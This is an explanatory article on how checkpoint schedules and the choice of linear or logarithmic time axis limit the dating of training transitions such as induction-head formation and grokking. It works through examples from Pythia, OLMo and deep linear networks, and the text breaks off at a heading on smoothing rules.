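# How checkpoint spacing and the choice of time axis limit the timing of neural network training transitions

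## Training transitions, detectors and saved checkpoints

A training transition is a comparatively rapid change in a neural network's behaviour or internal organisation partway through training. Researchers usually find transitions afterwards, by running the same measurement on copies of the network saved at different moments of training and noting where the result changes. Often they run several measurements and check whether the results all change at the same moment. The answer depends on the network, but also on how far apart the researchers saved the copies and what unit they use to count training time.

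### A training run

A neural network uses a large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output, and training adjusts these weights. At each step, the training program runs the network on one batch of examples, computes the loss (a measure of how wrong the outputs were), calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. In a language model, the examples are passages of text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network has to predict the next token. The loss on one prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token.

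The learning rate scales the size of each weight update, and it usually changes during training. A typical schedule raises it from near zero during an initial phase called warmup, then lowers it during a later phase called decay.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), for example, trained each of the small language models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* for 10,000 steps on about 10 billion tokens, so each batch held about a million tokens. The warmup lasted for the first 1.5 billion tokens, or roughly 1,500 steps.

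A checkpoint is a copy of the weights from one point in training. Saving one after every step is rarely practical. At two bytes per weight, a copy of a network with 13 billion weights takes 26 gigabytes, and 131,000 such copies would take about 3.4 petabytes. Measuring the copies also takes computation. One of the tests that Olsson and colleagues used removes the network's attention heads one at a time and reruns the network on 10,000 examples for each, at every checkpoint. The computation needed for a full set grows faster than the size of the network. They saved their small models every 50 steps, but had only 14 or 15 copies of each large one. The training program computes the loss at every step, but nearly everything else that happened between two checkpoints can be measured only by repeating the run.

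### Two transitions

The best-known transition in language models is the formation of induction heads. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, contain components called attention heads. At each position in a text, an attention head gives weights to earlier positions and carries information forward from those with large weights. An induction head continues repeated patterns. If "Marie Curie" appears early in a text and "Marie" appears again later, the head puts its weight on the token that followed the first "Marie", which makes "Curie" more likely as the next token. The induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer that copies information about the preceding token into each position. It can then find the position whose predecessor matches the current token. Because the two heads must be in different layers, an ordinary transformer requires at least two layers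 to do this.

The same group had named these heads in an earlier paper. In the 2022 study, they followed 34 models through training to see when the heads appear. In models with more than one layer, the heads appear abruptly within a window of training. The main text puts this window at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, but the technical details put it at 1 to 3 billion for the small models. In-context learning, the ability to predict better by drawing on the text so far, improves in the same window. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the loss on the 50th token of a passage minus the loss on the 500th. This difference stays below 0.15 nats (the unit of natural logarithms) before the window and settles at about 0.4 after it. A difference of 0.4 nats means the network gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th, taking a geometric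 average. The loss curve also has a small bump in the same window.

Grokking is the other standard case. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small datasets generated by simple algorithms, and found that accuracy on unseen examples could rise from chance to perfect well after the network had overfitted its training examples. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (Sivasankar, 2026) reports that a small transformer learning modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of remainders, commonly needs only a few hundred steps to fit its training examples but thousands more to do well on unseen ones. Test accuracy is nearly useless as a guide to progress during this wait. Measures that researchers build from knowledge of the eventual solution change much sooner, which is a large part of the reason for looking inside the network.

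### Signals and rules

A detector is a signal together with the rule that turns it into a date. The most familiar signals come from the network's outputs. They include the loss and scores on particular behaviours, such as accuracy on unseen sums, and they can disagree badly. Trott's *How a model got its weights* explains that each point on a loss curve averages over many contexts, so it combines many things that the network may be learning at different times. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) gives an example from Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". At step 2,000 the 160-million-parameter Pythia preferred the right name in only 32 per cent of such prompts, below the 50 per cent expected by chance, and it recovered soon afterwards. Its loss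 on ordinary text fell steadily from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000, so a detector that used only the loss would have missed the episode.

Component scores measure one part of the network. The prefix-matching score, for example, tests for induction heads. Researchers feed the network a random sequence of tokens that repeats, and record what share of a head's attention goes to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. Dahiya and Blondin followed a different head, which lowers the probability of the wrong name in the finished model. When accuracy was lowest, this head directed less than one per cent of its attention to the repeated mention of that name. The share grew over the same interval in which the behaviour recovered.

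Geometric measures summarise the shape of the weights, of the activations (the numbers that a network computes on its way to an output), or of the loss around the current weights. Effective rank is one of the simpler ones. It estimates how many independent directions a matrix really uses. If σ₁, σ₂, … are the matrix's singular values, which give its strength along each direction, and pᵢ is the share of σᵢ in their sum, then

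effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

The effective rank is 4 when four directions have equal strength, but about 1.2 when one of them carries 97 per cent of the total and the other three carry 1 per cent each. *How to Tame Grokking* (2026) tracks a related quantity, the effective dimensionality of a network's internal representations, and reports a rapid reorganisation near the onset of generalisation, mostly in the deeper layers.

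The local learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the parameters fit the data equally well. It describes the region of weights near the network's current ones where the loss is at most ε higher. As ε approaches zero, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. If the loss rises quadratically in all d directions, λ is d/2; if half of the directions leave the loss unchanged, it drops to d/4. A low λ therefore means that many neighbouring networks do equally well. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025), like other work in this area, treats this as low complexity. Researchers estimate λ by sampling weights around a checkpoint. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*,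 Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) used it on small transformers that first adopt a general method for fitting a line to data and later specialise to the particular problems in their training set. Their explanation is that the general method is simpler but less accurate, and that the balance between simplicity and accuracy shifts during training.

The rule for dating a transition matters as much as the signal it is applied to. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, defines both. The signal is the commutator defect, which measures how far apart the weights end up when the updates for two batches are applied in opposite orders. Its onset is the first measurement at which the median defect exceeds both ten times its starting level and a fixed floor of 20. The grokking time is the first step at which test accuracy reaches 98 per cent and stays there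 for three consecutive evaluations. Changing any of these numbers may change the measured times, even if the network is unchanged.

### Why researchers compare dates

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a trained model is a snapshot of a process, and that a scientific account has to explain why a behaviour developed as well as how the finished network produces it. An easy first step is to compare when changes occur during training. If a change inside the network coincides with a change in its behaviour, the two may be the same event described in different ways.

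Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads form and in-context learning improves at the same point in training in too many models for chance to be a good explanation. If two unrelated, abrupt changes could each fall anywhere in a run of 10,000 steps with 200 evenly spaced checkpoints, the chance that both fall between the same pair of checkpoints would be about 1 in 200, and seeing this in one model after another would make coincidence unlikely to be the cause. They also list what weakens the inference. Their large models had only about 15 checkpoints each, and they call agreement among so few points "less surprising and weaker evidence". With 15 checkpoints, two unrelated changes share an interval about 1 time in 14, if every interval is equally likely to contain either change. Ruling out chance also doesn't establish that the heads cause the improvement, because something else, such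 as a general ability to combine the work of different layers, might cause both. Finally, the 34 models are not independent trials, because all those trained on the same dataset received the same examples in the same order.

Researchers also use agreement with known transitions to support a new measurement. Lee and colleagues propose a way to track how strongly one training example affects the network's performance on another. As supporting evidence, they report that sudden changes in this measure in language models align with developmental stages already known from other work.

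When a signal changes before the transition, it is usually read as a possible warning or a possible cause. *ILDR* (2026) proposes a warning signal based on how cleanly a network's internal representations separate the classes. This measure could in principle reveal generalisation before test accuracy does, whereas the size of the weights tends to shift at or after the transition. Xu makes the stronger claim that the commutator defect plays a causal role. The defect rose before grokking in 11 of the 12 grokking runs on SCAN, a task of translating commands into actions, and in all 15 on a bracket-counting task. Perturbations that amplified it brought grokking forward by about 32 per cent on SCAN and about 50 per cent on the bracket-counting task.

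The lead alone is much weaker evidence than this suggests. Sivasankar had described one internal signal, a measure of how many hidden units settle on the same pattern, as a causal precursor of grokking, but has since withdrawn the claim. In all 179 runs that grokked, the network memorised its training set first, and on average memorisation came earlier than any of the internal signals, even though it is not a detector of the generalising solution. Anything that reliably happens early in training will precede anything that reliably happens late. The internal signal's timing was also only weakly correlated with when a particular run grokked (rank correlation 0.18).

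Changing when one event happens and checking whether the other shifts with it gives better evidence that the first causes the second. Olsson and colleagues altered their transformers so that a single layer was enough to build an induction head. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, which they otherwise never develop, and deeper models acquired it sooner. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues for this kind of experiment on the grounds that removing a head from the finished network shows that the behaviour depends on it at that checkpoint, but not whether the head's formation produced the ability. The experiment still requires dating both events precisely enough to show that they moved together.

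### Two events inside one gap

Suppose a network forms induction heads at step 4,200 and its in-context learning jumps at step 4,500, but the researchers have checkpoints only every 1,000 steps. The checkpoint at step 4,000 shows neither change and the one at step 5,000 shows both, so a rule that dates each change to the first checkpoint showing it dates both to step 5,000.

A detector's boundary is the date it assigns to a transition, and the gap is the distance between neighbouring checkpoints, here 1,000 steps. The lag is the time between two detectors' boundaries, and the detector with the earlier boundary leads. With a checkpoint at every step, the head detector would have led by 300 steps, but with these checkpoints both boundaries fall at the same checkpoint and the lag is zero. This is a tie, and the researchers would have had the same tie if in-context learning had improved first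 or if both changes had come at the same step.

When two events are 300 steps apart and checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, the events tie in seven out of ten placements. In the other three, a checkpoint falls between them, and the measured lag is 1,000 steps, more than three times the true lag.

These sizes are realistic. In earlier work on modular arithmetic, Xu found leads of 600 to 1,600 steps, and the public Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of training. A finer schedule does not always help. Sivasankar saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and planned to correct the comparison between internal signals and grokking for when each run memorised its training set. The correction had no effect because all runs of a given task memorised the training set at the same checkpoint.

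## Checkpoint schedules and the transitions each can resolve

A checkpoint schedule is the list of training steps at which a team saves a copy of the weights. Teams normally fix it before anyone knows when the interesting changes will happen, and anyone who studies the run later can use only the saved copies. Schedules vary widely. Around step 2,000, the released copies of a Pythia model are 1,000 steps apart, whereas Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, saved their models about every 150 steps. By step 100,000, Pythia has the closer spacing.

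### Gap and relative gap

Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart can resolve a change that takes 20,000 steps, but not one that takes 200. Many early changes in training are quick and many late ones are slow, so it also helps to know the relative gap, which is the gap divided by the step at which it begins. The relative gap is 100 per cent between steps 1,000 and 2,000, but only 1 per cent between steps 100,000 and 101,000. If the batch size stays constant, the relative gap is the same in steps and in tokens, so it is easier to compare across runs.

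A linear schedule saves a checkpoint every g steps, so it takes T/g checkpoints to cover T steps, and the gap relative to the step number shrinks throughout the run. A logarithmic schedule keeps this relative gap constant by multiplying each checkpoint's step number by a fixed ratio r to get the next. The relative gap is then r − 1, and going from step t₀ to step T takes about ln(T/t₀)/ln r checkpoints. With r = 2, 18 checkpoints cover a run from step 1 to step 131,072. With r = 1.1, the relative gap is 10 per cent.

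Suppose a team can save 100 checkpoints during a run of 143,000 steps, the length of the Pythia runs. If it spaces them evenly, they are 1,430 steps apart and the first comes at step 1,430, so they can't show when a change happened within the first thousand steps. If it uses a logarithmic schedule that starts at step 10 and places each checkpoint 10 per cent later than the last, about half of them come before step 1,430. By the end of the run, though, they are 13,000 steps apart, and a change that takes 1,000 steps will probably fall between two of them. A hybrid schedule uses one kind of spacing early and another later.

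### Pythia: logarithmic, then linear

*Pythia* (2023) introduced models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights. The team trained each size on two versions of the Pile, a large public collection of English text. Every run lasted about 143,000 steps of 2,097,152 tokens each. The team saved each model at step 0, at every power of two from 1 to 512, and then every 1,000 steps to the end, for a total of 154 checkpoints. Among the other model families that the paper lists for comparison, GPT-Neo had the most checkpoints, with 30.

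Relative to the training time elapsed, the early checkpoints are the sparsest in the run, although they are only a few steps apart at first. As a share of the steps already taken, the gap to the next checkpoint is 100 per cent at every doubling, 95 per cent between steps 512 and 1,000, and 100 per cent again between steps 1,000 and 2,000. It then falls to 50 per cent at step 2,000, 10 per cent at step 10,000 and 0.7 per cent at the end. Of the 154 checkpoints, 143 are in the evenly spaced part of the schedule.

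*Pythia* reports that, after step 65,000, models with 2.8 billion or more weights begin to show a correlation between their accuracy on a task and how often the relevant terms occur in the training data. The late checkpoints help to time this change because neighbouring ones are 1.5 per cent apart at that point. A schedule that only doubled the step number would have saved nothing between step 65,536 and step 131,072, near the end of the run.

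Researchers often use only some of the available checkpoints, so the schedule that limits their timing is the one they used. Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, tested when language models come to prefer correct grammatical forms, such as "books" over "book" after "I love". They used 27 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints: every one up to step 1,000, then step 3,000, then one every 10,000 steps from step 13,000. The relative gap between steps 3,000 and 13,000 is 333 per cent. They place the end of the rapid learning phase at 1 to 10 billion tokens, or roughly steps 480 to 4,770. Only three of their checkpoints fall in that range, so they could hardly have given a much narrower one.

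### A gap that grows with the step

Chang and colleagues object to schedules whose spacing changes abruptly, such as one that saves every 100 steps up to step 1,000 and every 1,000 steps after that. The gap between checkpoints grows tenfold at step 1,000, so a signal that changes at a steady rate will change ten times as much from one checkpoint to the next. A detector that compares successive checkpoints may then flag the change in spacing as a transition.

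Their remedy is to let the gap grow linearly with the step. Call the gap at step t s(t), let it start at s₀, and let it reach s₁ at the final step t₁. Then

s(t) = s₀ + kt, with k = (s₁ − s₀)/t₁.

They chose a starting gap of 100 steps, a final gap of 25,000 and a run of 1 million steps, so k is 0.0249. A gap of s(t) steps means 1/s(t) checkpoints per step. Summing this from 0 to t gives the number of checkpoints so far:

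n(t) = ∫₀ᵗ dx/(s₀ + kx) = (1/k) ln(1 + kt/s₀).

Solving for t gives the step of the nth checkpoint:

tₙ = (s₀/k)(exp(kn) − 1) ≈ 4,016 × (exp(0.0249n) − 1).

After rounding, the first checkpoint falls at step 101, the second at step 205 and the 221st at step 981,536. The next would fall after the end of the run. Including the copy saved at step 0, there are 222 checkpoints. Saving one every 100 steps would have required 10,000.

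The schedule changes from nearly linear to nearly logarithmic around step s₀/k, which is about 4,016. Well before that step, kt is small compared with s₀, so the gap between checkpoints stays close to 100 steps. Well after it, the gap is close to 2.5 per cent of the current step. Pythia uses the opposite order, with logarithmic spacing first and linear spacing later.

| Step | Pythia: gap in steps | Pythia: relative gap | Growing gap: gap in steps | Growing gap: relative gap |
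|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64 | 100% | 102 | 102% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 125 | 12.5% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 150 | 7.5% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 349 | 3.5% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 2,590 | 2.6% |

(Step 100 lies between Pythia's checkpoints at steps 64 and 128, so the first row gives the gap between those two. The figures for the growing gap come from the formula for s(t).)

Pythia has the smaller gap between checkpoints before step 128 and after about step 36,000. Between those points, the growing gap used by Chang and colleagues is smaller, by a factor of eight at step 1,000. However, each of their steps covers only 32,768 tokens, one sixty-fourth of Pythia's batch size, so the contrast is greater when the runs are matched by tokens. After 1 billion tokens, the relative gap is about 3 per cent in their runs and close to 100 per cent in Pythia's.

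The models change a lot during the period when their checkpoints are close together. After 100 steps, 99.8 per cent of the tokens they produced were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, 86.5 per cent of their completions contained the phrase "of the first". Around that time, their predictions most resembled simple word frequencies. Their resemblance to the statistics of two-, three-, four- and five-token sequences peaked later, in that order. Putting several peaks in order requires checkpoints between them, and this schedule has eight between steps 100 and 1,000 and about forty between 1,000 and 10,000, compared with Pythia's three and eight.

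### The induction-head window

The spacing of Pythia's early checkpoints matters because induction heads form early in training. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, cite Olsson and colleagues for a window of 1 to 3 billion tokens. In Pythia, this is steps 480 to 1,430, which include two checkpoints, at 512 and 1,000. The main text of Olsson and colleagues' *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* gives a later range of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or steps 1,190 to 2,380, which include only the checkpoint at 2,000. Depending on which range is right, Pythia has one or two checkpoints for separating the events inside the window.

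The heads may start to form even earlier in Pythia. Aoyama and colleagues trained small models with many combinations of batch size and context size (the number of tokens in each training passage). They dated the emergence of induction heads by fitting straight segments to the curve of the prefix-matching score and taking the first bend. The step U at which it occurs follows a simple formula, where B is the number of passages in a batch and C is the number of tokens in a passage:

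U = exp(13.26) / (B^0.37 × C^0.62).

Model size made no significant difference. Pythia has a batch size B of 1,024 sequences and a context length C of 2,048 tokens, which gives a first bend at about step 390, or 820 million tokens. The nearest checkpoints are at steps 256 and 512.

The process finishes much later. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compares three models with about a billion weights each and finds that the induction circuit of the one trained on the Pile reaches its final size at about 6 billion tokens, which is step 2,860 at Pythia's batch size. Training time increases sevenfold from step 390 to step 2,860, and Pythia has three checkpoints in that interval, at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000. The two dates come from different measurements, so the interval isn't a measured duration, but it gives a fair idea of how few checkpoints cover the process. The dip in name-choosing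 accuracy that Dahiya and Blondin found at step 2,000 is in the same interval, and the checkpoints on either side of it are at steps 1,000 and 3,000.

For their own runs, Aoyama and colleagues saved 30 checkpoints over 1 billion tokens: at 250,000 and 500,000 tokens, then every million up to 10 million, every 10 million up to 100 million, and every 100 million to the end. This spacing is close to logarithmic on average, but the relative gap between checkpoints varies. It is 100 per cent between 10 million and 20 million tokens, 11 per cent between 90 million and 100 million, and 100 per cent again between 100 million and 200 million. A transition just after 100 million tokens is therefore much harder to date than one just before it, even if both have the same relative width.

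### OLMo and Apertus

OLMo is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data along with the weights. The original release had a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, so the first one after initialization came at 4 billion tokens. Aoyama and colleagues thought this was probably too late to capture induction heads forming, and concluded that Pythia was the only available family with early enough checkpoints.

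That judgement may not hold for every OLMo model. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* also examines an OLMo model and an OLMoE model, which uses only part of its weights for each token. Both were trained on the DCLM dataset, and their induction circuits reached final size only after 20 to 23 billion tokens. Saving a checkpoint every 4 billion tokens would give about five checkpoints before that point, though the circuits could still start forming before the first one.

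OLMo 3, the current generation, has the same gap at the start of training. The earliest trained checkpoint that Shirin Abkenar and colleagues used is from step 1,000, and they note that the project has released no checkpoints near the point where the models start to learn grammatical forms. The run they studied covers about 5.9 trillion tokens in 1,413,814 steps, or about 4.2 million tokens a step, so step 1,000 again comes at about 4.2 billion tokens. Pythia starts learning grammatical forms by about 100 million tokens. If OLMo 3 needs the same amount of text, it starts learning them at around step 24, between the untrained network and the first trained checkpoint.

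OLMo 3 has many more checkpoints later in training. Wen, Wu and colleagues report in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* that it has hundreds of intermediate checkpoints, while Apertus, another family with open training data, has a little over 40. Forty evenly spaced checkpoints would be 2.5 per cent of the run apart. In a run of several trillion tokens, the first would come after tens of billions of tokens, probably long after induction heads have formed. Apertus is useful for studying slow changes in the middle and late parts of training.

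*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) tracks retrieval heads, which are attention heads that fetch a particular piece of information from far back in a text, through 45 checkpoints of an OLMo-2 run, from 84 billion to 3,859 billion tokens. The number of these heads stayed at about 100 until roughly 2,014 billion tokens, then rose sharply to between 300 and 449. The checkpoints are 86 billion tokens apart on average, which is about 4 per cent of the token count where the rise begins. If the token count had doubled between checkpoints, starting from the first, the nearest checkpoints would have been at 1,344 and 2,688 billion tokens, and the start of the rise could only have been placed somewhere between them.

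Forty-five checkpoints were enough to detect the increase in the number of heads, but not to determine whether it began before or after the fall in a second measure, the size of certain vectors that the heads use. The paper does not test the order, because the series is short, neighbouring values are strongly correlated and there is only one training run.

### The case for logarithmic spacing

Logarithmic spacing makes sense if late transitions take time in proportion to how late they occur. This is provably true for deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no nonlinear functions between them, so the output is the input multiplied by one matrix after another. The extra layers don't expand what the network can represent, but training still produces long plateaus followed by rapid improvement. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics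 of learning*, solved the training equations for a network with two layers of weights.

When the inputs are uncorrelated, the task breaks up into separate patterns that connect input to output, each with a strength s. Let u be the strength with which the network currently reproduces one pattern. It starts at a small value u₀ and approaches s. If the learning rate is small and the two layers start with equal weights, then

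τ du/dt = 2u(s − u),

where τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. While u is tiny, so is its rate of growth, because each layer learns in proportion to the strength of the other. Growth is fastest at u = s/2 and slows as u approaches s, which produces an S-shaped curve. Integrating the equation gives the time needed to reach any value of u:

t = (τ/2s) ln[u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u))].

At the midpoint u equals s/2, and for small u₀ the time is approximately (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀). To find the width of the transition, compare the times at which u reaches 10 and 90 per cent of s. The fraction u/(s − u) rises from 1/9 to 9 between them, a factor of 81, so the width is (τ/2s) ln 81. Dividing the width by the midpoint gives

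width / midpoint ≈ ln 81 / ln(s/u₀).

The factor τ/2s cancels from the ratio. A pattern half as strong takes twice as long both to reach its midpoint and to get from 10 to 90 per cent, provided it starts from the same fraction of its final strength. If all patterns instead start from the same u₀, the ratio depends on s only through a logarithm.

With a learning rate of 0.0005, which Saxe and colleagues used in a simulation, τ is 2,000. If u₀/s is 0.001, a pattern of strength 10 reaches its midpoint at step 691, and its transition lasts 439 steps. A pattern of strength 0.1 reaches its midpoint near step 69,000, and its transition lasts about 44,000 steps. Saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps would put about 44 checkpoints inside the later transition but would miss the earlier one more often than not. A logarithmic schedule puts the same number of checkpoints in both.

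The number of checkpoints that fall inside a transition depends on the starting value. With u₀/s = 0.001, the pattern reaches 10 per cent of its final strength at 4.71 units of τ/2s and 90 per cent at 9.10 units, so the transition spans a factor of 1.93 in time. The number of checkpoints inside it is ln 1.93 divided by ln r, which is about one with doubling and about seven with 10 per cent spacing. With smaller starting weights, the transition spans a smaller factor in time, so fewer checkpoints fall inside it.

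| Starting strength u₀/s | Factor in time from 10% to 90% | Checkpoints inside, with doubling | With 10% spacing | With 2.5% spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.83 | 1.5 | 11 | 42 |
| 0.001 | 1.93 | 1.0 | 7 | 27 |
| 0.000001 | 1.38 | 0.5 | 3 | 13 |

Doubling is therefore too coarse even in the setting that favours logarithmic spacing. It can show that a transition happened, but one checkpoint inside the transition is unlikely to reveal the shape of the curve or the order of two events along it. A spacing of 2.5 per cent, which the growing-gap schedule approaches late in the run, is fine enough to recover either.

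A language model differs greatly from a deep linear network because it has nonlinear functions between its layers, its learning rate usually changes during training, and its abilities often depend on one another, as an induction head depends on the head that copies the preceding token. Saxe and colleagues found that a nonlinear network followed similar curves on one task, but warned that this similarity probably depends on the problem. The derivation is a reason to expect many transitions to be wider the later they occur, but it doesn't guarantee this for any particular transition.

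### Late transitions that are brief

Experiments on induction heads show that a transition can come later without becoming slower. When Aoyama and colleagues shortened the training passages, the heads emerged after more steps and the prefix-matching score then rose less steeply, much as in the linear network. When they reduced the batch size instead, the heads again emerged later, but the steepness did not change consistently. By their formula, cutting the batch from 512 passages to 4 delays the heads about sixfold. If the rise still takes roughly as many steps, its width relative to its date falls to about a sixth of what it was. Training on data with fewer repeated word pairs flattened the rise without significantly moving its start.

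A logarithmic schedule resolves late, brief transitions poorly. Suppose a change takes 500 steps at around step 100,000. With 10 per cent spacing, the gap between checkpoints there is about 10,000 steps, so the chance that a checkpoint falls inside the change is 5 per cent. The chance is 19 per cent with the growing gap and 50 per cent with Pythia's constant gap of 1,000 steps.

Checkpoints on either side of a lasting change will at least show that something happened between them, but they may miss a change that reverses. Wen and colleagues report that the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 scored 81 per cent on a small arithmetic test after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0 per cent after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion. With a relative gap of 2.5 per cent between checkpoints, the next checkpoint after the one at 2.17 trillion tokens would have come at 2.22 trillion, and the two scores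 might well have matched.

### Sharpness on linear and logarithmic axes

An informal rule of thumb holds that every known transition takes up a reasonably large share of a run's length on a logarithmic axis, perhaps more than 5 per cent. A run of 143,000 steps, measured from step 1, has a logarithmic length of ln 143,000, or 11.9. Five per cent of that is 0.59, so a transition of that length ends at 1.8 times the step at which it began. In the deep linear network, the transition takes up 5.5 per cent when u₀/s is 0.001, but only 2.7 per cent when u₀/s is one in a million.

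*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* provides the best support for the rule. The window in its main text covers a doubling of training time, or 7.5 per cent of the logarithmic axis in a run of 10,000 steps. The small models had around 50 checkpoints in that window, so sparse checkpoints can't explain why it looks wide.

In other cases, they may be. A doubling of the step number takes up 5.8 per cent of Pythia's logarithmic axis. Researchers using the released checkpoints could not show that a transition before step 2,000 was much narrower than this, even if it took only ten steps. A list of known transitions drawn mostly from such schedules would therefore support the rule even if it were false. The OLMo 3 result also counts against the rule, unless one excludes changes that reverse themselves.

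The choice of axis has a large effect on how sharp a transition looks. One that spans a factor of 1.93 takes up 5.5 per cent of the logarithmic axis of a 143,000-step run wherever it occurs. On a linear axis, it takes up 0.7 per cent of the run if it begins at step 1,000, and a plot will show what looks like a vertical jump. If it begins at step 50,000 it takes up a third of the run and looks like a gentle slope. (Switching axes can also move the date that some detectors assign.)

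Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, report a transition that is sharp on a linear axis. They trained a 3.6-million-parameter model on the text of Shakespeare, one character at a time, from five random starting points, and tracked the words it produced over 600 units of training. They counted correctly spelled words in short windows of the output and measured how far the counts departed from what random scattering would produce. Two measures of this departure changed abruptly at steps 230 to 250, although the loss curves showed nothing unusual. Because the change appears without logarithmic rescaling, they argue that it is a property of learning itself.

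If the transition does run from step 230 to step 250, it covers 1.3 per cent of the logarithmic axis, well below the 5 per cent in the rule. But the evidence for such a narrow band is thin. The methods section doesn't specify how often the model was sampled. The individual measurements the paper describes are from steps 0, 150, 250, 300, 350, 500 and 599, and identifying a band 20 steps wide would need measurements no more than 20 steps apart.

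The paper's descriptions also suggest a broader transition. It calls step 250 the onset, describes step 300 as approaching the transition, and places step 350 in the transition band. The number of different correct words grows fastest between steps 250 and 400. A transition from step 230 to step 400 would take up 8.6 per cent of the logarithmic axis, well within the rule. That figure is uncertain because Hong and Hong use both "step" and "epoch" (normally a full pass through the training data) for the same axis. If one unit stood for 100 weight updates, the logarithmic axis would be longer and the share would drop to 5.0 per cent.

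The Shakespeare model doesn't refute the rule, but the rule is too loose to settle how closely to space checkpoints, because sharpness varies too much from model to model. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* reports an example from much later in training, when many heads begin attending to the marker at the start of the text. This change is sharp in OLMo, where it is halfway complete at 264 billion tokens. In OLMoE, which was trained on the same data, it is gradual and reaches the halfway point at 419 billion.

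## Dating one boundary from saved checkpoints

If a score is below its threshold at step 4,000 and above it at step 5,000, it crossed the threshold somewhere between those steps. Narrowing this down from these two checkpoints alone requires an assumption about the curve between them. Statisticians call this interval censoring, where an observer knows that an event happened between two inspections but not when. Even if a paper reports a single step, the boundary is known only to within 1,000 steps. Most detectors also process the checkpoint values before dating the boundary, which can shift or widen the interval.

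### A crossing between two checkpoints

Researchers often report the later end of the interval because it is the first checkpoint that shows the change. If the crossing is equally likely to fall anywhere in the interval, this date is 500 steps late on average and at most 1,000 steps late. The midpoint, 4,500, is never off by more than 500 steps, and under the same assumption its early and late errors average to zero. It is the better choice when a calculation needs one number, but both ends of the interval should still be reported with it.

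Interpolation uses the measured values as well. Draw a straight line between them and find where it meets the threshold. If the score is y₀ at step a and y₁ at step b, and the threshold is c, then

date = a + (b − a)(c − y₀)/(y₁ − y₀).

If the score is 0.2 at step 4,000 and 0.7 at step 5,000, linear interpolation puts the crossing of a 0.5 threshold at step 4,600. This assumes that the score rises steadily between the two checkpoints. If it instead jumps from 0.2 to 0.7 within 20 steps, the formula gives 4,600 whether the jump came at step 4,050 or step 4,950, because the result depends on the heights of the two plateaus and not on when the jump happened.

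How wrong interpolation can be depends on the width of the transition compared with the gap. For a noise-free S-shaped (logistic) curve and a threshold halfway up, the worst cases with a 1,000-step gap are:

| Steps from 10% to 90% of the rise | Largest interpolation error |
|---|---|
| 4,000 | about 10 steps |
| 1,000 | about 105 steps |
| 100 | about 410 steps |

Interpolation is justified when several checkpoints fall inside the transition. When none do, it is hardly better than taking the midpoint between the checkpoints on either side, though it looks far more precise. One way to check is to leave out every other checkpoint, interpolate across the wider gaps, and compare the results with the values measured at the omitted checkpoints.

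Measurement noise also limits how precisely a transition can be dated. Suppose two checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart and repeated measurements of the same checkpoint differ by 0.05. If the score rises by 0.5 between the checkpoints, the noise moves the interpolated date by about 100 steps. If the score rises by only 0.1, the same noise moves the date by about 500 steps.

### The lowest point of a curve

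Some detectors date a transition to the minimum or maximum of a signal. Suppose the loss on some test is 2.10 at step 4,000, 2.00 at step 5,000 and 2.06 at step 6,000. Even if the curve has only one low point, that point can lie anywhere between steps 4,000 and 6,000. The interval for a minimum is therefore two checkpoint gaps wide, twice as wide as the interval for a crossing.

A parabola through the three points gives a sharper estimate. If the values are y₋, y₀ and y₊, the gap is g and the middle checkpoint is at step t, the parabola's lowest point is at

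t + (g/2)(y₋ − y₊)/(y₋ − 2y₀ + y₊),

which here is step 5,125. This requires a curve that is smooth on the scale of the gap and values with little noise. Near its lowest point a curve is almost flat, so small errors in the loss become large errors in the date. If the loss is only 0.01 above its minimum 5,000 steps away, an error of 0.0004 is as large as the difference between the minimum and a point 1,000 steps from it.

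Closer checkpoints don't solve this. Carroll and colleagues saved their small regression transformers at least every 100 steps for 150,000 steps, and defined the critical time as the checkpoint with the lowest loss on regression problems from outside the training set. For networks trained on 128 to 724 different problems, this falls between steps 14,700 and 39,900. For 1,024 problems it is 145,300, and for larger numbers it is 138,000, 141,000 or 150,000, with no consistent trend as the number of problems grows. These late dates are spread over 12,000 steps, or 120 checkpoint gaps. Specialising in so many problems brings little benefit, so the loss may never clearly turn upwards, and small fluctuations then determine which checkpoint has the lowest loss. Step 150,000 is also the end of the run, so a critical time of 150,000 means only that the loss had not visibly turned by then, and the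 interval has no upper bound.

### Smoothing and persistence rules

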